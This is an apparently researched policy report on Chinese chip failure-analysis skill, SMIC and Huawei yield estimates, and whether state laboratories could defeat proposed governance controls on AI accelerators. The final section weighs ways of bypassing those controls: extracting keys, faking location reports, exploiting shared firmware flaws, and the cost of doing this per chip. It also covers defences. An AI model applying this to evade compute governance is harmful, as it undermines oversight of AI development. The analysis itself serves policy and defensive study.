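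The centre that owns an instrument grants permission to use it alone. The table compares four sets of rules: Westlake University's *聚焦离子束-电子束双束电镜-飞行时间二次离子质谱联用系统 Helios 5 UX 标准操作规程* (2023), South China University of Technology's *微纳电子平台管理细则（试行）*, ShanghaiTech University's *生物电镜平台 200kV 电镜（Talos Arctica） Autoloader 系统独立操作培训与考核详则* (2023) and, from Taiwan, National Taiwan University's *臺大材料系 FEI FIB自行操作鑑定辦法*.

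| University | Task | Training before working alone | Permission lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlake University | Using a dual-beam | Three stages and an exam | Two idle months |
| South China University of Technology | Using a FIB | As long as the engineer decides, then theory and practical exams | – |
| ShanghaiTech University | Loading samples into a 200-kilovolt TEM | Practice twice a week, with an exam within three months | Three idle months |
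| National Taiwan University | Using a FIB | 12 supervised hours and a three-hour exam | Six idle months |

Westlake's trainees must already be good at using an SEM. Within a week, the staff explain the rules and the physics, then teach sample handling and the standard procedure. Each trainee then books supervised sessions on their own samples, preferably within two weeks, and asks for the exam when they feel ready. A competent SEM user could qualify in about a month. Anyone who fails must pay one and a half times the original fee to train again, and a research group pays for any damage its trainee causes.

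Candidates in the Taiwanese exam have to produce a usable TEM sample. The pass mark is 80 out of 100, and examiners deduct 30 points for an error that ruins the sample or could damage the instrument, so one such error is enough to fail.

South China University of Technology is more cautious. It puts FIBs and complex probe stations in its most demanding class, along with ion implanters, and its full-time engineers normally run the equipment in that class. Users who pass the exams get permission only for particular recipes. A student in such a laboratory may finish a doctorate with many TEM images but little experience cutting the samples.

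Students also take their skills with them when they leave. ShanghaiTech recommends training only people who will need its microscopes for at least two more years. Under the *FIB/SEM 訓練流程* of Taiwan's National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, a laboratory's new licence holder overlaps with the old one for three months before the old licence expires, and each holder has to help train another user.

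### From ordinary samples to advanced chips

Westlake's standard procedure describes every cut. After attaching the slice to its holder, the operator thins it with progressively weaker ion currents, from 1.2 nanoamperes down to 0.09, tilting it slightly one way and then the other to work on each face. The thickness falls to 300–500 nm, then 100–150 nm, then about 50 nm, where 3-kilovolt electrons begin to pass through.

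A 50 nm slice is still too thick to isolate a single fin on a 5 nm chip. The operator has to keep thinning and stop at the right fin without bending the slice, which requires recognising the chip's structure in the SEM image during the cut. None of these university rules covers that skill.

Practice probably matters more than instruction. If a lamella takes two hours, a student with one free afternoon a week might cut 100 in a year, while a full-time engineer would cut about 1,000. A reasonable guess is that a trainee needs six months to two years to become dependable on 5 nm chips, depending on how many samples the employer lets them ruin.

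Few universities are likely to own a nanoprober, so most people in China who use one must have learned in a chip plant, in a commercial laboratory, or from the supplier's engineers.

Suppliers' engineers help experienced users too. CIQTEK (2025) describes a project at the University of Science and Technology of China that went beyond what its dual-beam could normally do. CIQTEK's application engineers worked on the experiment with the university's staff and supplied a software upgrade. CIQTEK has ties to the university, so the praise in its article is not independent, but the visit matters because the university is on the Entity List. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a US licence to support advanced chip production in China, which limits what American suppliers can teach a chip plant's staff in person.

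### Evidence of skill

Ohnuki's account is useful because he had little reason to flatter his hosts. In 2016 China had 66 of the world's roughly 300 aberration-corrected microscopes, and he was struck by the number and ambition of its young researchers, many of whom had returned from government-funded study abroad. But some of their talks showed weaknesses on closer inspection. He thought the field cared too much about atomic resolution, and that its institutions cooperated badly and ran and maintained their instruments poorly.

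That last criticism matters most for failure analysis, which depends on instruments that work every day. It is also ten years old, and some Chinese centres now publish papers on this subject. *Open Management Strategy and Utilization Rate Improvement for Scanning Electron Microscope* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an institute in Ningbo taught researchers to run an SEM themselves, which eased the pressure on the testing service and kept the instrument busier. *Training and Maintenance of the Scanning Electron Microscope-Based Electron Beam Lithography System* (Han and Zhu) describes a similar scheme at Soochow University, where users get extra sessions on the difficult steps and share maintenance with staff.

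Chinese researchers also publish improved ways to make lamellae, though mostly for other materials. *Research on Technological Innovations in Preparing Heterogeneous TEM Samples Using FIB-SEM* deals with battery electrodes, where conventional methods have a low success rate because the structure is uneven. It describes changes to how the protective layer is applied and how the sample is thinned, followed by cleaning in stages. Chips pose a related problem, because copper, insulator and silicon wear away at different speeds under the beam. In *Fabrication of In-situ Heating TEM Specimen*, Lin, Liang and colleagues had to fit a slice onto a tiny heating chip, so they changed the order of lifting out and thinning and finished with a low-voltage beam. *Recent Advances in FIB-SEM for Microstructural Characterization of Metallic Materials*, a review from a Beijing university, covers metals.

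This work shows that Chinese university staff can adapt a procedure when the standard one fails, but it is weak evidence about work on 5 nm chips. Commercial laboratories have good reason to keep their recipes secret, so the engineers with the most relevant skill probably publish the least. Better evidence of their skill is that customers keep paying Wintech Nano for work on fairly modern chips.

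### Recruitment, shortages and pay

Some expertise came to the mainland with companies from Taiwan and Singapore, such as MA-tek and Wintech Nano. Individual recruitment is harder to trace. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 mainland companies, including SMIC, over illegal recruitment of Taiwanese engineers. The case concerns chip engineers in general, so it is unclear how many worked in failure analysis.

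The evidence of a shortage of good operators is also indirect. The Ningbo institute trained its own users partly because its testing service was overloaded, and Wintech Nano says it relies heavily on individual experts. Both are consistent with a shortage, but the institute's service could equally have been overloaded because it had too few microscopes.

After its profit of 91 million yuan, Giga Force had 578 million yuan of revenue left to cover all its costs, or about 480,000 yuan per employee. Average pay must be well below that, because the money also covered instruments, materials, rent and tax. A good nanoprobing engineer could earn far more than the average.

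### How far automation replaces experts

Automation should reduce the need for operators more than the need for experts. Once an engineer has worked out a cut, software can repeat it, even overnight. But someone still has to choose the site, write the recipe and decide whether an odd-looking structure is a defect or damage from the ion beam.

At Westlake University, a newly qualified user may cut a lamella by hand, but only advanced users may run AutoTEM 5, which does it automatically. The university may fear an expensive collision during an unattended run, since its manual tells operators to keep a hand near the Escape key whenever the stage moves. Peking University is more relaxed. Its two-day course on slicing frozen cells, *冷冻双束电镜 Aquilos 2 培训* (2025), includes a demonstration of AutoTEM and limits each hands-on group to six people.

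Software could save a chip plant a lot of labour. If a plant needed 200 lamellae a day and each took two hours by hand, the work would take 400 hours, or 50 operators on eight-hour shifts. If software reduced the hands-on time to 15 minutes per lamella, six or seven people could do it. The saving would be smaller if many automatic cuts failed and an expert had to fix them.

Tescan says that its newest ion column makes automated TEM preparation up to 40 percent faster. If that means 40 percent less machine time, a two-hour job would take 72 minutes and a plant could manage with fewer dual-beams. The figure is a vendor's maximum with no stated baseline, and it measures speed, not whether automation replaces skill. A more useful test of that would be to count how many usable lamellae the software finishes on an advanced chip without help.

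Automation helps commercial laboratories less than it helps chip plants. A plant cuts the same structure thousands of times, so writing a recipe soon saves more work than it takes, while a commercial laboratory may see a new design every day. Laboratories that replace imported dual-beams with Chinese ones could even need more skilled operators, because CIQTEK's DB550 seems to lack comparable automation.

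## What chip yields at SMIC and Huawei show about failure analysis

SMIC has shipped three generations of 7 nm-class chips since about 2022, all without extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Its engineers must therefore be able to find defects a few nanometres across and work out what caused them. It is much harder to tell how well they do this, because neither SMIC nor Huawei appears to publish yields for these chips, and most outside figures come from analysts or unnamed sources.

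### How a chip plant raises its yield

A plant raises its yield by repeating the same steps. Testers check every chip on a finished wafer and record which ones fail and how. Engineers sort the failures by symptom, pick a common type, and locate the defect in a few of the failed chips. They cut through the defect, image it, work out which production step caused it, and change that step. Then they process new wafers and test again. If that type of failure has become rarer, they move on to the next most common one.

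An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the plant, so cutting failure analysis from ten days to two would shorten a full loop by less than a tenth. Because processing takes so long, plants run many loops at once and often put test wafers through only the few steps under study. If such a short run takes two weeks, saving the same eight days shortens the loop by a third, so a fast laboratory matters most to plants that work this way.

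When a tester reads a wrong value from a memory cell, it also records the cell's row and column, so the engineer can skip much of the optical work of finding the fault. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest memory cell on SMIC's N+3 process covers 0.026 square micrometres, or about 228 by 114 nm, which is usually too small an area for optical instruments to isolate. Plants often fill their first test chips on a new process with memory because its faults are easier to locate.

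### Yield and chip size

The simplest model of yield treats fatal defects as specks that land on the wafer at random, independently of one another. If D is the number of fatal defects per unit area, a chip of area A catches A·D of them on average. The chance that it catches none follows from the Poisson distribution:

yield = exp(−A·D)

A chip of 1 cm² is a little smaller than a flagship phone processor, and one of 6 cm² is a large AI accelerator.

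| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of a 6 cm² accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% |

Large chips gain the most from each fix. Suppose D is 0.5 and one cause, such as copper bridges between neighbouring wires, contributes 0.2 of that 0.5. Removing it raises the small chip's yield by about a fifth and more than triples the accelerator's.

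Real chips usually have higher yields than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so they ruin some chips several times over and spare others. Designers also include spare cores in AI chips so that faulty ones can be switched off. If spare cores could make up for defects anywhere in 4 of the accelerator's 6 cm², only defects in the other 2 cm² would ruin a chip, and at D = 0.5 the yield would be 37 percent instead of 5. A quoted yield for an AI chip can therefore mean either the share without defects or the share that Huawei can sell, and the two may differ widely.

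### What teardowns have measured

Most of what outsiders know about SMIC's latest processes comes from cutting up finished products. SMIC had published no roadmap naming these processes when Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip went on sale, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Ahmad and Wagner's firm reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made with N+1, its first 7 nm-class process. N+2 followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, and SMIC also used it for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the Kirin 9030 as an N+3 chip.

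Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC reduced the gate pitch from about 63 nm to 57 nm and the height of a standard cell, the basic block of logic, from 252 nm to 228 nm. Together, these changes fit about 22 percent more cells into the same area. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6.

No teardown has yet confirmed a SMIC process that matches TSMC's 5 nm class. TechInsights found SMIC's N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner project that a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on par with TSMC's N5. Some capacity estimates combine 7 nm and 5 nm, which can give the impression that SMIC already makes both.

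Teardowns are the best evidence of what SMIC can make, but they give no direct evidence of yield, because the chips examined have all passed their tests and gone on sale. They show that SMIC can make some difficult structures. On N+3 the fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and tall, thin fins are fragile. The trenches for the finest wires also taper noticeably toward the bottom. A slight taper helps copper fill a trench without leaving voids, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute this larger taper to the tight pitch and the trench's depth. SMIC's engineers would need many cross-sections and TEM images of their own to get such shapes right.

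### Estimates of yield

Most published yield figures are for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The lowest comes from a Korean report on the Ascend 910B, but translators disagree about its key phrase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. The phrase could mean that four out of five chips were useless, or that four out of five had defects but could still work with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware doubts the first reading because a 20 percent yield would make production financially unreasonable.

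In February 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing industry sources, that the yield of the newer Ascend 910C had improved to nearly 40 percent. Tsai and Li write in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. Three months later Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, estimated the yield at about 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

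To illustrate how yield falls as chips get larger, the research institute Epoch AI assumed that 70 percent of Kirin 9020 phone chips work. This is the only yield figure for a phone chip.

These figures are easier to compare as defect densities. The 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, with the same design as the 910B's, and the Kirin 9020 measures 137 mm². The last column applies the Poisson formula to a single die.

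| Chip | Date | Yield | Basis | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | – | 20% on the worse reading | Korean press report | 0.24 |
| Ascend 910C | February 2025 | Nearly 40% | Unnamed industry sources | 0.14 |
| Ascend 910C | May 2025 | About 30% | Mizuho analyst's estimate | 0.18 |
| Kirin 9020 | 2026 | 70% | Assumption for illustration | 0.26 |

The four estimates are closer together than they look, since all imply between 0.14 and 0.26 defects per cm². If 30 percent of Ascend dies work, about 78 percent of phone chips made on the same process would work, so reports that SMIC has a "30 percent yield" mean little unless they name the chip. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) repeats a rumour of 30 percent for SMIC's 7 nm process without naming a chip. If the figure applied to a phone chip, only about 0.3 percent of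 665 mm² dies would work, which is too few to sustain a business.

Analysts may agree partly because they talk to the same people and read one another's work. The 910C is also a poor guide to SMIC. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies before US sanctions stopped it, and that Huawei has them all. Epoch AI adds that a teardown found TSMC dies inside a 910C.

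Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that the CSIS researchers' industry sources also said only about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. If the Financial Times' 40 percent includes those losses, the yield of the dies alone would be about 53 percent, and the defect density would be 0.09 instead of 0.14. Tsai and Li relay a report that the chip is made on SMIC's N+2 process, but it is unclear whether the sources separated SMIC's dies from TSMC's.

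Huawei's next design may be better evidence than any of these numbers. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller because it now depends much more on SMIC. At the defect density implied by Epoch AI's phone-chip assumption, the smaller size would raise the yield per die from 18 percent to 35 percent. Huawei gave up 40 percent of the logic area for this higher yield, which suggests its engineers did not expect SMIC's defect density to fall quickly.

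### Production volumes

Chip volumes can put a lower limit on yield if the number of wafers is known. The table groups the main figures by type of evidence.

| Quantity | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with Kirin chips shipped, August 2023 to October 2026 | Over 100 million | Huawei's statement |
| Ascend chips, 2025 | 700,000 to 800,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| Huawei AI accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | Market-research data |
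| Ascend chips, all of 2026 | 1.5 million | Analysts' estimate |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 wafers a month | Analysts' estimate |
| China's capacity at 7 nm and 5 nm, early 2026 | 20,000 wafers a month | Unnamed sources |

The Kirin total comes from Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone-chip products, in Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). The Ascend production estimates come from Epoch AI. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports the 2026 shipment data from the research firm IDC. The two capacity figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and from Nikkei Asia's sources, as reported by MForum.ru.

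The Kirin figure is the most informative. A 300 mm wafer holds about 460 chips the size of the Kirin 9020. If 70 percent of them work, making 100 million chips takes about 310,000 wafers, or about 8,000 a month since August 2023. At a 30 percent yield, it would take 19,000 wafers a month. That is nearly all the capacity that Nikkei's sources attribute to the whole country in early 2026, and SMIC presumably had less in 2023. Almost no capacity would have been left for AI chips.

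So the yield of SMIC's phone chips has probably been well above 30 percent. The argument is weaker if SemiAnalysis' higher capacity estimate is right, or if Huawei's total, which the company doesn't break down, includes many devices with smaller chips or chips made on older processes.

Ascend volumes are much weaker evidence about yield, because a million AI chips need few wafers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Their dies would take about 3,500 wafers a month at a 35 percent yield and 12,500 at 10 percent, not counting packaging losses. SMIC could supply either amount if its capacity is 45,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the logic dies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point instead to SMIC's limited output.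 If they are right, poor yield could be one reason for the shortage.

Statements by Huawei's executives need the same caution. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, who leads the company, claims Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators there in the first half of 2026, over 100,000 more than Huawei's, though Xu may have been describing later months. His admission that Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers is more believable, because it doesn't flatter the company.

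SMIC's accounts don't settle the question either, because their totals cover every process the company runs. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), and had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). Its co-chief executive attributed much of the growth to power-management and other supporting chips, which don't need a 7 nm process.

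### Inferring skill from yield

SMIC could hardly have brought 32.5 nm wiring into volume production by trial and error, because engineers who don't know why chips fail have hundreds of settings to vary and must wait weeks for each result. At the least, someone at SMIC, or working for it, must regularly cut good lamellae at this scale and interpret them correctly. Tom's Hardware assumes that SMIC already uses TEMs to improve its 7 nm yields, and that is almost certainly right.

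A low yield does not show that failure analysis is poor, because engineers can find a defect's cause without being able to remove it. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst, expects SMIC's repeated patterning of its finest wires to cause significant yield problems on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. A TEM image may show that a contact landed several nanometres to one side of its wire. If the lithography machine can't align the layers any better, engineers can work around the error by widening the spacing or adjusting the process, but they can't eliminate it.

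If SMIC's process had 0.20 fatal defects per cm², 0.15 of them caused by lithography limits, about 26 percent of 665 mm² dies would work. Even if a perfect failure-analysis laboratory helped engineers remove every other defect, the yield would rise to only 37 percent. In such a case, it would be hard to tell from yield alone whether a laboratory was excellent or mediocre.

Plants also catch many defects before a chip reaches the failure-analysis laboratory. In-line inspection tools, from foreign suppliers and Chinese ones such as Dongfang Jingyuan, can reveal a contaminated layer within hours, months before the wafer is finished. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, says China is still behind in high-end metrology, the measurement of wafers during production. SMIC's yield could be low because it has too few good inspection tools,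 even if its failure-analysis engineers are first-rate. Good inspection could also make up for a weak laboratory.

SMIC and Huawei engineers also have the layout of the chips they examine, working units for comparison, and many failed units to study, so their results overstate what they could do with a chip they didn't design.

The speed at which yield improves would be better evidence about failure analysis than the yield itself, because it depends more directly on how quickly engineers find the causes of failures. The published estimates aren't consistent enough to measure that speed. They come from different people and may mix SMIC's dies with TSMC's. They also fall from 40 to 30 percent within three months of 2025, probably because the sources differ and not because yield declined. Two figures for the same chip, a year apart and from the same source, would measure the speed better than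 all of these estimates.

The pace at which SMIC has introduced new processes is the closest substitute for direct evidence about its failure analysis. It went from N+1 to N+2 in about a year and from N+2 to N+3 in a little over two, mostly with equipment it bought before 2022. Each new process brought new kinds of defect, so its engineers have evidently kept finding and fixing them at a reasonable speed. They may have had help, since SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei works with SMIC on process technology, and either company can send samples to a commercial laboratory such as Giga Force. It is unclear how much of the skill is SMIC's own.

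Hua Hong's yields could soon provide better evidence. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group. If Hua Hong's plants reach good yields quickly, the necessary skill is probably common in China or easy to teach.

The other is Huawei's Kirin 9050, which Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) describes as the first chip to use the company's LogicFolding design. LogicFolding splits the logic between two dies, which Huawei bonds face to face. An infrared camera can't image one die's transistors through the back of the other, because the wiring of both dies is in between. If 70 percent of each kind of die worked and Huawei bonded them without testing first, only 49 percent of the pairs would work, even with perfect bonding. Huawei has said the chip is in mass production but hasn't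 given a yield figure.

The evidence is weakest on nanoprobing. SMIC could have reached its present yields mostly through memory tests, in-line inspection and cross-sections, with only occasional measurements of single transistors. The teardowns, yield estimates and shipment figures don't show how often its engineers probe single transistors or how often they succeed.

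## Whether this capability could defeat governed AI accelerators

A Chinese state laboratory with good imported instruments could probably defeat the controls on a single AI chip if it had enough samples and a few years. Doing the same to the thousands of chips in a large cluster would cost far more, unless the first success exposed a flaw that every chip shares. Both judgements are based on proposed designs and general experience, because no accelerator on sale appears to have controls designed to withstand such a laboratory.

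### Proposed controls

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes a security module on each data-centre chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) is genuine and up to date, and that the chip has a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence periodically, and the chip stops working if the licence lapses.

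*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions that pass. It could cap the computation used to train one model, or limit how many chips work together. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, it wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

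A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is. It sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server.

Of the proposed ways to govern AI chips, location checks are the closest to being ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and classes software-based location tracking as near-term. Hardware off-switches, on-chip counting of computation and hardware-enforced licences still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-proof chips will take one to five years to develop.

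How much a failure-analysis laboratory would help someone defeat a governed chip depends on the type of control. If a chip only reports its location, the owner of a smuggled one can disconnect it from the internet and keep using it, though the exporter would notice that the reports had stopped. The owner would need a laboratory only to fake the reports, and perhaps not even for that. An operating licence is harder to get around because the chip stops working without one.

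### US legislation and sales to China

In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring the simplest of these controls. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the final text of the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
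- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that companies in allied countries can sell to China.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

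The Chip Security Act would require much less than CNAS proposed. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, using techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording seems to rule out tamper-proof enclosures, which do not exist yet for AI chips. On-site audits would also satisfy the requirement, so a chip might comply without any new hardware. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that the bill as introduced did not cover what happens if someone compromises a chip's secure environment or fakes its location.

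Nvidia's trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are.

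Legal sales to China have almost stopped. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and a cap of half the quantity sold to American customers. None of them is a control on the chip itself. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them.

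Beijing has limited these imports too. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. A state laboratory could therefore get as many recent Nvidia chips as it needed to study their security features. Chips with stronger controls would be scarcer if the AI Overwatch Act passes, because smugglers would have to bring them into China.

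### How attacking a chip differs from failure analysis

A failure-analysis engineer works on a familiar chip with no defenses against inspection, has plenty of copies, and can destroy them in the process. An attacker usually has none of these advantages, and better instruments make up for only some of them.

| Difficulty for the attacker | What better instruments improve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
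| The design is unknown | Speed and accuracy of imaging each layer | Working out what the circuit does |
| The chip must often keep working | Finer cuts, less damage | Getting through the package, memory and cooling without breaking them |
| Defences may erase secrets | Very little | An erased secret leaves nothing to find |
| Samples may be few | Success rate per sample | How many chips the laboratory can obtain |

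A laboratory that did not know an accelerator's design might have to image the whole chip to find its security block. An SEM that meets the conditions of the US control on chip-imaging microscopes can take images about 42 micrometres across, so one layer of a 6 cm² accelerator would need about 340,000 images. At 10 million pixels a second, one microscope would take two and a half months to image each layer. If the laboratory knew where the security block was, and the block covered 1 square millimetre, imaging it would take about three hours per layer.

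Some designers intend to publish the layout. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source so that rival governments can check it for hidden back doors. An attacker would then start with much the same documents a failure-analysis engineer has. Security would depend on the secret keys and the enclosure, as good security engineers prefer.

Keeping the chip working matters if the attacker wants to use it afterwards, for example to run it without a licence. An attacker who only wants a key can destroy the chip, provided the key survives long enough to be read. Failure-analysis engineers have little practice at preserving either a working chip or a stored key, since they normally cut their samples into slices. Circuit edit is the exception, because its purpose is to produce a modified chip that works. Chinese laboratories' experience with circuit edit is therefore more relevant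 than their skill with TEMs, but there is much less public evidence about it.

Microscopes help least against designs that erase their secrets. If the enclosure wipes the key when someone opens it, an atomic-resolution TEM will show an intact memory cell that no longer holds the key. A laboratory can learn how the tamper sensors fail by studying them on chips it is willing to lose, but this depends more on having enough chips and time than on microscope resolution.

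The number of chips a laboratory needs depends on its success rate. If one attempt in 50 succeeds, 100 chips give an 87 percent chance of at least one success, while 10 chips give only 18 percent. If a better instrument raised the rate to one in 10, the laboratory would have about the same chance with 10 chips as with 50 at the lower rate.

### Breaking one chip in time

Some people think a state laboratory with these instruments will eventually break any single chip, because the chip's defences are fixed when it leaves the factory, while the attacker can keep trying new methods for years. Designers of these controls largely agree. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the enclosure could not initially be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access. Ansari accepts that states with failure-analysis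 laboratories can realistically edit circuits, probe them and reverse-engineer whole designs.

Breaking a single chip can also be enough to defeat the controls. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a powerful AI model so that only approved chips can run it. A laboratory that extracted the model from one of those chips could copy it to any number of others, and no later repair to the hardware would undo this. Training a leading model costs far more than buying a few dual-beam microscopes, so the cost of the attack hardly matters.

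The weakness of this position is that "eventually" may be too late. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A laboratory that took six years to bypass a licence would be unlocking old hardware. The time limit is less strict for stealing a model, but a stolen model also loses value as better ones appear.

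It is also unclear how close Chinese laboratories are to this capability. No known report from 2025 or 2026 assesses specific Chinese state laboratories for this kind of work, though intelligence agencies may have written some. Ansari's analysis treats all capable states alike. The indirect evidence is mixed. SMIC's yields show skill on Chinese designs, and the weapons laboratory CAEP has repeatedly obtained restricted goods. But it is not known whether CAEP or CEPREI, the industry ministry's reliability institute, has ever probed a transistor on a 5 nm chip, let alone got past a defence against probing.

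### Cost per chip

Others focus more on the cost of breaking each additional chip than on whether a laboratory can break one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an attacker who must repeat delicate work on each one may find it cheaper to buy uncontrolled chips. Ansari calls it economically implausible, even for highly capable states, to edit or probe thousands of chips individually.

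That depends on how long each chip takes, which nobody has published. The table assumes that each dual-beam runs 6,000 hours a year. It prices machine time at 3,000 yuan per hour, because Westlake University charges outside customers 6,000 yuan per TEM sample and the table assumes that each sample takes two hours.

| Machine time per chip | Cost per chip | Dual-beams needed to treat 10,000 chips in a year |
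|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 30,000 yuan | 17 |
| 40 hours | 120,000 yuan | 67 |
| 200 hours | 600,000 yuan | 333 |

At 40 hours per chip, the work would cost about $17,000. High-end accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a government that could not get them any other way might pay. At 200 hours the plan looks hopeless, because it would tie up a large part of China's imported dual-beams. In either case, if half the chips were ruined, each success would cost an extra accelerator, which could easily be the largest expense.

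Designers can increase the time needed to attack each chip. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator, each of which checks the licence and controls some essential logic. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the chip. If an attacker had to disable every block and each took a minute, the attack would take about 167 hours per chip. However, Ansari doubts that blocks of 40,000 transistors have room for strong defences against simpler attacks that need no ion beam.

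Which keys a chip holds matters even more than how many hours an attack takes. In a good licensing scheme, the issuer signs each licence with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the chip holds only the matching public key to check the signature. A laboratory that reads every bit in the chip therefore still cannot forge a licence. For a location check, however, the chip must hold its own private key to sign replies. An attacker who stole that key could impersonate that chip, but no others unless the manufacturer gave all its chips the same key.

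This position is weakest against flaws shared by every chip of a model. A laboratory might take apart a few chips to recover their firmware, find a programming mistake and then exploit it cheaply on all the others. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers used a software flaw to extract a key from the IBM 4758, a security module with strong physical defences. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips should stop working unless they install a firmware update every few months. This would limit the life of a software flaw, but an update might not fix a flaw in the silicon.

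Ansari thinks a compromised supply chain is a more serious threat from states, because a back door added during design, manufacture or packaging could affect an entire production run. Adding one requires access to people and factories, so more electron microscopes in Chinese laboratories would not help, except perhaps in designing a change that inspectors would miss.

### Evidence of tampering and inspections

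A third group would accept that states can break chips, and would try to catch those that do. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Chips would need seals or enclosures that an attacker cannot open and restore without leaving a trace, and inspectors would examine a random sample of them.

A tamper-evident chip is easier to build than a tamper-proof one, and random inspections are more likely to catch cheating when it is done on a large scale. If inspectors examine a random share p of the chips and an owner has tampered with n of them, the chance that they pick at least one tampered chip is approximately 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

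| Chips tampered with | Inspectors examine 1% | Inspectors examine 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

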